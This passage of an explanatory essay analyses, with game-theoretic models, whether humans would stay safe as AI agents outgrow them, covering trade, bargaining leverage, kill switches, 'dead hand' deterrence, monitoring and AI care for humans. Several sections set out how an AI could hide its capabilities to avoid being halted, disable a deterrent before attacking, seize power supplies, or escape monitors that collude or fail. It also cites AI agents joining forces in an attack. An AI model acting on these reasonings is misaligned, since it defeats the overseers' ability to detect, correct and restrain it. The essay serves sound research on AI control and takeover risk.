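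History gives reason to doubt that such ties are enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carole Pateman's *The Sexual Contract* argues that men kept up an unwritten agreement to dominate women, and Charles Mills's *The Racial Contract* argues that white people kept up a similar agreement to dominate people who weren't white. In colonial societies, settlers often took land from the people who lived there while enforcing property law among themselves, and they did not generally go on to take each other's land. The people they excluded could work, trade and fight back, so they had more to bargain with than Hume's helpless creatures, but a clear dividing line was still enough to exclude them.

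This is serious evidence against Hanson's argument as a general rule. The argument is more plausible where humans and AI agents are thoroughly mixed and many agents would lose if humans were robbed. Hanson makes his forecast conditional on robots gaining power gradually and peacefully, and respecting the law at each step.

### When the weakest party can tip the balance

Humans may also be protected because strong agents need their help against each other. Suppose agents A and B each have a strength of 10, humans together have 1, and the stronger side always wins. Whichever agent the humans join then wins, 11 to 10.

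If two AI agents, A and B, each have a strength of 10 and humans have a strength of 1, any two of the three can beat the third. A and B together beat humans by 20 to 1, and either agent with human help beats the other by 11 to 10. Humans are therefore as important to the outcome as either agent, although they have a tenth of its strength. But if A has a strength of 12, it beats B and humans together by 12 to 11, so human help can no longer change who wins.

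The number of agents matters as much as their strength:

| Strengths of the agents | Strength of humans | Closest contest in which humans take part | Can humans change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 1 | 11 to 10 | Yes |
| 12, 10 | 1 | 11 to 12 | No |
| 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 11 to 20, or 21 to 10 | No |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 21 to 20 | Yes |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 21 to 30, or 31 to 20 | No |

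Humans can decide a conflict between equal agents only if the two sides have the same number of agents, which requires an even total. With an odd total, one side always has at least one more agent, and humans are too weak to make up the difference. The five equal agents at the start of this example could therefore ignore humans, but if one disappeared, the remaining four would have to take humans into account.

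Even when humans can tip the balance, they need to use this power carefully. If they help A defeat B and the two winners share B's strength equally, A has 15 and humans have 6. Humans are stronger than before, but nobody is left to help them against A. They do better by promising to side with whichever agent is attacked. A hesitates to attack B because its strength of 10 would face a combined 11. This is a small-scale version of the pledge that *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes.

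The pledge cannot protect humans if A and B attack them together, since the two agents would win easily. Humans are protected instead because each agent may want their help later and would gain little from robbing them now. If A has a strength of 12 and B has 10, A loses this reason for restraint, but B gains a reason to help humans grow. If human strength rose to 3, B and humans together would have 13 and could beat A again.

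### How long the balance would last

With two agents, humans can decide which side is stronger only while their strength is greater than the gap between the agents. This gap widens as the agents grow, even if both grow at the same rate. Suppose A starts with a strength of 10.5 and B with 10, a gap of 0.5, while humans stay at 1. When both agents have doubled, A has 21 and B has 20, so the gap is 1 and humans can only create a tie by joining B. If both agents keep growing at the same rate, A will be stronger than B and the humans combined.

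If the agents' strength doubles every T months and humans have a constant strength H, the balance lasts for

$$t = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{A_0-B_0}\right)$$

months, where A₀ and B₀ are the agents' strengths at the start. The table applies this to an agent B with a strength of 10 and humans with a strength of 1.

| A's lead over B at the start | Strength doubles every four months | Strength doubles every month |
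|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 1 month |
| 1% | about 13 months | about 3 months |
| 0.1% | about 27 months | about 7 months |

Making the agents more equal at the start gains humans little time, since halving the gap delays the end of the balance by only the time the agents take to double once. Slow human growth also helps only slightly. With a 5% lead and agents that double every four months, humans who doubled their own strength every two years would extend the balance from 4 months to about 4.8. They would have to grow as fast as the agents to preserve it indefinitely.

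The sudden change at a particular strength comes from the assumption that the stronger side always wins. If decisiveness is lower, human help always improves B's chance of winning at least slightly. Under the ratio formula with m equal to 1, humans with a strength of 1 raise B's chance from 50% to 52.4% when A and B each have a strength of 10, and from 45.5% to 47.8% when A has 12 and B has 10. But if both agents grow from 10 to 1,000 while humans stay at 1, human help adds only about a fortieth of a percentage point.

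## What could take the place of equality

Rough equality matters in Hobbes's argument for peace because it means that even the strongest person can expect to lose more than he gains by attacking others. Other facts could have the same effect. The victim's future work may be worth more to the attacker than anything he could take, or the victim may be able to destroy what the attacker wants. Someone stronger than both of them may punish the attack. And an attacker who cares about the victim loses something by hurting him.

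### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems legal rights so that both humans and AIs benefit from peace. Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner can switch it off or reprogram it, and the courts and police will support the owner. Salib and Goldstein call this a state of nature because the law leaves one side unprotected. In their model, humans and AIs can each either leave the other side alone or attack, which means trying to disempower it permanently.

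| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example, and a court can enforce a deal of that size. They propose this because a treaty against fighting would not help. If one side broke the treaty and won, no court would remain to hear the case. In the model, each side gains 3 from a deal that both honour. If one side breaks the deal, the court orders compensation, and each still gains 2 after the cost of the lawsuit.

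A successful attack ends all trade, so a party has to compare a gain of 5,000 now with a gain of 3 per deal for as long as the peace lasts. Peace is the better choice if it lasts for at least 1,667 deals, which bring in 5,001.

That total treats a deal in the distant future as worth just as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would only increase the number of deals required. This is true for mild discounting but not in general. If δ is the weight a party gives to the next deal relative to the present one, an endless series of deals is worth

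$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{which exceeds } 5{,}000 \text{ only if } \delta > 0.9994.$$

At δ = 0.999, trade is never worth more than 3,000, however long it lasts. This objection doesn't defeat the argument, because humans and AIs might make millions of deals a day, and δ would then be very close to 1. But it means peace depends on how quickly trade produces wealth compared with how much an attacker could seize at once.

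Even when trade is worth more, each side has reason to attack if it expects the other to. Let V be the value of continued trade and p the chance that the other side attacks. Trading is then the better choice when

$$(V-5{,}000)(1-p) > 1{,}000\,p.$$

If V is 10,000, a party should trade unless it thinks the other side is more than 83% likely to attack. If V is 5,100, a 10% chance of attack is enough to make striking first better. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs rights early to reduce suspicion of an attack. Humans could take everything a weak AI produces, so paying it instead would be evidence that they intend to keep trading with stronger ones.

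Evidence about people supports the argument that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these cases had something to offer each other and could hurt each other, so we can learn little from them about trade with a party that nobody can hurt.

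Salib and Goldstein also mention that the Inquisition in early modern Portugal singled out the richest Jewish merchants and took their assets, although this damaged the country's trade. They use the case to show that merchants need legal protection from harm as well as the right to make contracts. It also shows that being useful to a society does not protect people from a robber who keeps the loot while others bear most of the loss. One AI agent might rob humans in this way even if AI agents as a whole would gain more by trading with them.

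### Trading with bandits

The traders in this model can go to court, but Leeson, the economist who wrote about pirate constitutions, also studied people who had to trade with robbers and had no court. In the 19th century, armed caravans travelled into the interior of what is now Angola to get ivory, rubber and beeswax. The villages that produced these goods were often too weak to stop the caravans from taking them.

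Many villagers responded by keeping very little in stock, so that a caravan would find nothing worth stealing. The caravan could instead pay in advance for goods that the villagers would collect before its next visit. It then needed the villagers to stay alive and free to work, because otherwise they could not repay their debt.

Selling on credit protected the villagers without making them any stronger, but only because their wealth was work they had not yet done. It would have failed if the caravans had known how to gather the ivory themselves, or had found it easier to carry off the villagers and force them to work. Humans might be able to sell to AI agents on credit while the agents needed their skills. Humans who lived on savings, land or shares in a power station would be as open to plunder as a village with a full storehouse.

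### How strong an AI could become and still trade

Salib and Goldstein divide AIs by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power AI whatever its goals are, so giving it rights makes little difference to safety. A moderate-power AI has roughly human-level abilities, though they could be well above or below that level. It might win or lose a war against humans, and the war would use up a lot of resources. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity.

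Their argument applies to moderate-power AIs. They concede that a high-power AI would have no reason to cooperate, because it could attack with almost no losses and would gain almost nothing from trade. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs considered for rights are already this strong.

Rights might also help a moderate-power AI become a high-power one, since it could spend its earnings on chips, research or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AIs a right to improve or copy themselves or to keep their activities private, and they would require AIs to report how they use their compute. The penalty for breaking these rules would depend on how much the violation helped the AI escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Threatening deletion would not deter an AI that already expects to be deleted, but these penalties could if it has property to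 lose.

The proposal is meant to preserve by law the limit on growth that Hobbes could take for granted. This can work only while the people enforcing the law can detect violations and are stronger than the violator.

### Comparative advantage

Salib and Goldstein think AIs could become very powerful before trade with humans stopped being worthwhile, because humans might be useful to an AI that was better than them at everything. Their example is a tax lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Alice is twice as fast. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less than Alice does by preparing them.

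The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that humans could keep well-paid jobs for the same reason. However capable AIs become, the compute to run them will be limited, and it may be too valuable to use for work that humans can do.

Whether this protects humans depends on which resource the AI is short of. Suppose a robot can repair a cooling pump using 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity and an hour of time on an AI chip, while a human technician needs 100 kilowatt-hours for her food, heating and transport but no AI chip. An AI with plenty of electricity but too few chips should hire the technician. An AI short of electricity should use the robot, because the energy the technician consumes could power ten robots. Smith acknowledges this exception, as do Salib and Goldstein, who write that an AI in the second situation would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let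 humans starve in the dark".

They add that a more powerful AI might remove the conflict by inventing fusion reactors, which would leave it short of chips instead. That is possible, but more chips need more electricity and land, so the shortage could return.

Comparative advantage also does not determine how much Betty earns. An agent will not pay a human more than it would cost to do the work another way. If a robot can do a technician's daily work for $2, she cannot charge more than $2, even if she is the best person for the job and her food costs $10. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage at something after the invention of the tractor, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half. The theory also applies only if Alice pays Betty instead of robbing her.

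### How much leverage humans would need

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when a bargain with an AI would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI existed. This is a more demanding test than peace, because a peaceful bargain only has to give each party more than it would have if bargaining failed (its disagreement point). An AI could make that outcome very bad for humans, who might then accept a peaceful deal that left them worse off than if they had never built the AI.

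Mohseni's model has one unit of resources to divide. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. It uses three main quantities:

- **θ** is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. At θ = 0 it can do nothing alone, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need humans at all.
- **γ** is the cost that humans can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
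- **x_h** is the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.

The share of resources that would leave humans as well off as they were before AI, x_h, may be small, because humans can do more with the same land and energy once they have the AI's inventions. In Mohseni's example, humans with a share x have a welfare of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so sx was 1. They reach the same welfare afterwards when sx is again 1, so x_h = 1/s.

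Suppose first that the AI cares only about its own output. If it makes a deal, it keeps a fraction 1 − x of the most it could produce. If bargaining fails, it keeps all the resources but works at only θ of its full productivity and loses γ in the conflict, which leaves it with θ − γ. It therefore accepts a deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ − γ. Humans need x to be greater than x_h. Both can be satisfied only if

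$$x_h < 1-\theta+\gamma.$$

The term 1 − θ measures how much the AI needs humans, and γ measures how much humans can hurt it. These are humans' two kinds of leverage, and together they must exceed the share that humans need. The table shows what this requires when s is 5, so that x_h is 0.2. It assumes that humans can keep working for the AI on that share or less.

| AI's independence θ | Largest share the AI would give up for human help alone | Cost γ that humans must be able to impose |
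|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | None |
| 0.8 | 20% | Anything above 0 |
| 0.9 | 10% | More than 0.1 |
| 1 | 0% | More than 0.2 |

So trade alone stops being enough once the AI can do 80% as well without humans as with them. The AI's capability does not affect this threshold, because an AI that is twice as capable produces twice as much both with and without human help.

The AI's capability does affect how much leverage humans get from threats. Suppose humans can destroy 30 units of the AI's output, however much it produces. If it could produce 100 units, γ, the share they can destroy, is 0.3, and they have enough leverage even when the AI doesn't need them. If it could produce 1,000 units, γ falls to 0.03. Humans would then need s to be above 33, so that they could live as well as before on less than 3% of the resources. Their position therefore depends on whether the AI's inventions raise human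 productivity as fast as its own.

Even when some deal would satisfy both sides, they may reach a different one. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer humans only enough to keep them working or what they would have if talks failed, whichever was more. In one of Mohseni's calculations, the AI becomes more independent and drives a harder bargain over time. A deal that would leave both sides better off remains possible until θ reaches about 0.67, but humans fall below their old position at about 0.34. Competition between AIs could raise the human share, though never above 1 − θ.

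Mohseni assumes that as AIs become more capable, they will need humans less, bargain harder, and become harder to hurt and more able to hurt humans, so the model does not show that they will become independent of humans. He points out that new jobs for humans might keep appearing, in which case AIs might always need them. But he is probably right that anyone relying on trade should watch how much of the work of supplying chips and power still requires humans, since AI test scores do not measure this.

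### Whether humans would be cheap to leave alone

An AI that no longer needs humans might also have little reason to harm them. Mohseni attributes this reply to Matthew Barnett, who argued in 2024 that we should consider giving AIs more freedom. If an enormous economy could keep every human in comfort with a tiny fraction of its output, a war to recover that fraction might not be worth fighting.

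Mohseni agrees that humans lose nothing if the AI can get everything it wants without taking what they have. But an AI that would give up only a little by leaving humans their resources still needs a reason to do so. If it neither needs nor fears humans and always has a use for more resources, it loses something with every unit it leaves them. It could get those resources without attacking humans, by outbidding them for land and energy.

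The disagreement is therefore mostly about what AIs will want. Barnett's reply is strong for goals that a limited amount of resources can satisfy. An agent whose only task is to run one factory, for example, has no obvious use for a second river. The reply is weak for goals that have no limit, because an agent that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible can always use another power station.

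Mohseni adds that humans may want more than comfort. If they also value being able to correct the AI, granting them that ability could make the AI lose its goal, and this loss does not shrink as the economy grows.

### Making AI agents vulnerable on purpose

If AI agents are not naturally vulnerable, humans could try to make them so, for example by limiting copying so that each agent runs only in a few known places. Whoever controlled those places could stop the agent, which would restore something like the vulnerability that Hobbes assumed. But a single hidden copy would defeat the limit, and an agent with human helpers would need only one of them to make it.

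Another possible substitute for equality is a switch that shuts down every copy of a dangerous AI. Salib and Goldstein point out that it could deter an attack without being fully reliable. Suppose, using their payoffs, that an attack is worth 5,000 to the AI if the switch fails and nothing if it works, while peace is worth 3,000. The AI should then keep the peace if the switch has more than a 40% chance of working.

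Another proposal is to threaten something that AIs value more than humans do. One example is a "dead hand", a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI took over. It is named after a Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead. Most everyday computing runs on ordinary chips, so humans could manage without the most advanced ones. This makes the threat more believable than a threat to shut down the internet, which would hurt humans badly.

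A dead hand would also have weaknesses. Crippling the factories would leave existing chips running, perhaps for years, and an AI could use that time to rebuild. It could also try to disable the dead hand before attacking. Mohseni's γ is the loss multiplied by the chance that it happens. If the dead hand would cut the AI's output by 30% but had only a 50% chance of working, γ would be 0.15, too low in the example where humans need 0.2.

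A relationship that rests only on threats also gives the AI a lasting reason to get rid of those threats. Unlike an AI that benefits from trading with humans, an AI that only fears them would be better off without them. Humans would have to keep improving their threats as the AI looked for ways around them.

### Stopping development before leverage runs out

Humans have more leverage now than they may have later, and they can use it to halt the development of more capable AI. Because a growing AI cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, humans may halt even when going ahead could have benefited both sides. Mohseni calculates that, in an example with two periods, humans halt wastefully in 65% of the possible later situations if the AI does not care about them at all.

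A moderate amount of care makes this worse. When α, the weight the AI gives to human welfare, is 0.8 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete alignment), wasteful halts rise to 86% of situations. The AI's care gives humans a better deal in the first period, so they have more to lose by going ahead. The halts disappear only once α passes about 0.995. These percentages depend on the numbers Mohseni chose, but the mechanism is plausible. People content with their present AI would be sensible to refuse an upgrade they could not control.

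A policy of halting also requires humans to know when to halt. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable. If an AI gains V by being allowed to continue, and tests have a probability η of detecting that it is hiding its abilities, then hiding them is worthwhile whenever it costs less than

$$(1-\eta)\,V.$$

With V at 100 and η at 0.3, a capable AI should hide its abilities unless hiding lowers its payoff by 70 or more. This is true whether or not the AI cares about humans, since both kinds want to continue. Mohseni shows that if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, all of them will hide and humans will let them continue. He therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, and recommends setting up ways to bind AIs to future terms while humans can still refuse to go ahead.

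### Who would hold the leverage

A threat or a bottleneck can give bargaining power only to the people who control it, not to humans as a whole. Mohseni considers an AI that depends on something that any of several identical groups of people can supply. The groups undercut one another until the winner gets no more than it would have had without a deal, however much the AI needs what they supply.

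If an AI needed the electricians of only one town out of a hundred, the electricians of all hundred towns would have leverage only if they bargained together and nobody made a separate deal. The owner of the only factory that could make a certain chip would have leverage without organising anybody.

Mohseni gives an example in which 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI does not care about anyone, this elite stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92. The rest of the population, even when θ is only 0.5, needs α, the AI's level of care, to be at least 0.81 to be better off. Most of this gap comes from his assumption that ordinary people bargain less effectively and would suffer more in a conflict. When he gives them the elite's advantages, they need no care from the AI at θ = 0.5 either.

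The assumption is reasonable for now, since a few large companies own most of the world's AI compute. Controlling chips might therefore restrain AI agents but still leave most people dependent on the companies or governments that control the chips. Mohseni calls the question of whether those owners would share their gains "the alignment question, asked of people".

The owners could also threaten other humans. A government with a switch for every AI data centre could turn off a rival country's hospitals and banks along with its AI agents. Several governments might share control, so that none could use the switch alone, but in an emergency they might then agree too late.

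### A common power

Hobbes's answer to the state of nature was a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who broke an agreement. Human governments could do this among AI agents as long as the governments were stronger than any group of agents likely to resist them. Hobbes recognised that a sovereign can lose the strength to rule. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he says that subjects are obliged to obey a sovereign only as long as he can protect them.

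If no human government were strong enough, the sovereign might have to be an AI. Hobbes thought a king would usually rule in his subjects' interest because he needed them. In chapter 19, he argues that no king can be rich or safe if his subjects are poor or too weak to fight his enemies. This strongest reason for trusting Hobbes's king would not apply to an AI sovereign with its own robots and power stations, because it could be rich and safe while its human subjects starved.

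Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether good institutions could make up for the lack of rough equality. He imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution, with authority over a limited task such as checking that countries keep their treaties. Humans can overrule or dismiss it, and its authority expires unless they renew it. He assumes that it at least tries to do its job.

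Rost judges this arrangement by six conditions. The authority should be legitimate and accountable, people should be able to correct it, and it should not dominate them. It should also keep to matters that lower levels of government cannot handle, and society should be able to cope if it fails. He finds structural problems with four of these conditions. Better institutions might solve the problems of scope and failure, but he thinks those of legitimacy and domination require new political theory.

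The problem of legitimacy is that people cannot judge reasons they cannot understand. Rost distinguishes between AI reasoning that is hidden, which better research tools might reveal, and AI reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it. If an AI governs well because it can think in ways humans can't, limiting it to reasoning they can follow would remove that advantage.

Rost uses "domination" to mean the power to interfere in people's lives at will, whether or not anyone exercises it. A slave with a kind master is still dominated. Hobbes would not have accepted domination as an objection, since he thought any real sovereign must have such power, but he would have had to worry about what kept the master kind.

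Rost's most useful point is about accountability. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint him. If explanation, questioning and reappointment each have a 20% chance of failing as checks, and they fail independently, all three fail together only 0.8% of the time. But when a sovereign is far more capable than its overseers, all three checks depend on whether the overseers can judge its work. If they can't, they won't understand its explanations, know what to ask or recognise when to replace it. The chance that every check fails could then be close to 20%.

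Rost compares the power to dismiss such an AI with the Roman office of dictator. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus received almost unlimited power to deal with a military emergency, and he gave it up after sixteen days. But he was one man among many Romans. He cared about their opinion, and they could have punished him for staying. The power to dismiss an AI sovereign would work only if the AI accepted dismissal even though it could refuse.

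Rost considers only one AI, but notes that several with different goals might check each other. This would restore some of the equality that Hobbes relied on, though only among the AIs. These checks would fail if the AIs joined forces, as agents running on different models did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Agents that care about humans

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that AI agents care about humans only as a means to something else. An agent that values human welfare for its own sake has a reason to protect humans even if they can neither help nor hurt it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that humans will survive only if AIs care for them as a mother cares for her baby, a familiar case of a strong party serving a helpless one.

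Mohseni calculates how much care an AI would need once it had become fully independent. Let κ be its capability, meaning the output it gets from each unit of resources. Giving humans the share x_h costs it κx_h in output and gives them their old level of welfare, which is about 0.63 in his example. The weight it gives to human welfare must then satisfy

$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + 0.63}.$$

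The table shows this minimum for two cases. In one, resources in human hands remain five times as productive as before AI. In the other, their productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability.

| AI capability κ | Minimum α if s stays at 5 | Minimum α if s rises with κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.24 |

The contrast between the columns matters more than exact values such as 0.24, which depend on the units for measuring the AI's output and human welfare. If the AI keeps finding more valuable uses for resources while humans do not, a fixed amount of care protects humans less and less, until care has to be almost perfect. If humans benefit from progress at the same rate, or the AI's goal has a limit, moderate care can be enough.

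Training might also produce care for the wrong thing. Developers can't measure human welfare directly, so they might reward an AI for something that usually goes with it, such as people's reports that they are satisfied. If only half of what the AI cares about tracks actual welfare, Mohseni's formula reduces an α of 0.9 to an effective 0.82. That reduction may be too small, because the formula treats the other half as a constant that the AI can't influence. An AI that could make people report satisfaction they did not feel might do them serious harm.

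Mohseni's model treats care as something the AI weighs against its other goals. An agent might instead have a fixed rule against taking what belongs to humans, much as most people would not consider murdering a neighbour for his garden, however valuable it became. It would not need to care more as it grew more capable, because it would not be weighing care against its other goals. But it would need to understand the rule correctly in situations its developers had not foreseen, and a rule against theft might not stop it from buying all the farmland.

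### Whether care would last

If several AI agents care about humans, each may leave the giving to the others. Mohseni shows that when agents decide separately how much to give, an agent gives only if every agent that cares more has given everything it has. The most generous agents therefore grow more slowly, and the less generous ones come to hold most of the resources. If even one agent with resources cares too little, the human share falls over time to x_h or below.

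This result assumes that a caring agent can only give things away. Such an agent might help humans more by defending their property, or by refusing to trade with agents that rob them. A single caring agent strong enough to do this could protect humans even if the other agents did not care about them, although humans would then depend on that agent.

A similar problem arises within one population of AIs if developers and users keep copying the versions that gather the most resources. Suppose aligned versions leave a share x_a of their resources to humans and misaligned versions leave nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned version with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. The misaligned versions spread when

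$$\sigma q < x_a.$$

If aligned versions give humans 20% of their resources, and offenders that give nothing lose half of theirs when caught, monitors have to catch more than 40% of offenders to stop them from spreading. More generous AIs are harder to protect because offenders have a bigger advantage over them.

The monitors may themselves be AIs from the same population. If misaligned monitors don't report offenders, the detection rate falls as misalignment spreads. Suppose monitors would catch 90% of offenders if every monitor were aligned. With the same penalty, misaligned versions die out if they make up less than about 56% of the population and take over if they make up more. A population could therefore seem stable for a long time and then change quickly.

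Developers choose which models to copy, and customers may prefer ones that treat them well, so AIs that keep more for themselves won't necessarily spread. This is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection, and people have bred dogs to be friendly for thousands of years. Mohseni counts such choices as a kind of penalty, since a model loses everything when its developer retires it. But these choices work only if developers and customers can tell which models are friendly.

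Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Humans would qualify, but they may catch fewer offenders as AIs get better at hiding what they do. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 30%, even a penalty of half an offender's resources would no longer protect AIs that gave humans 20%.
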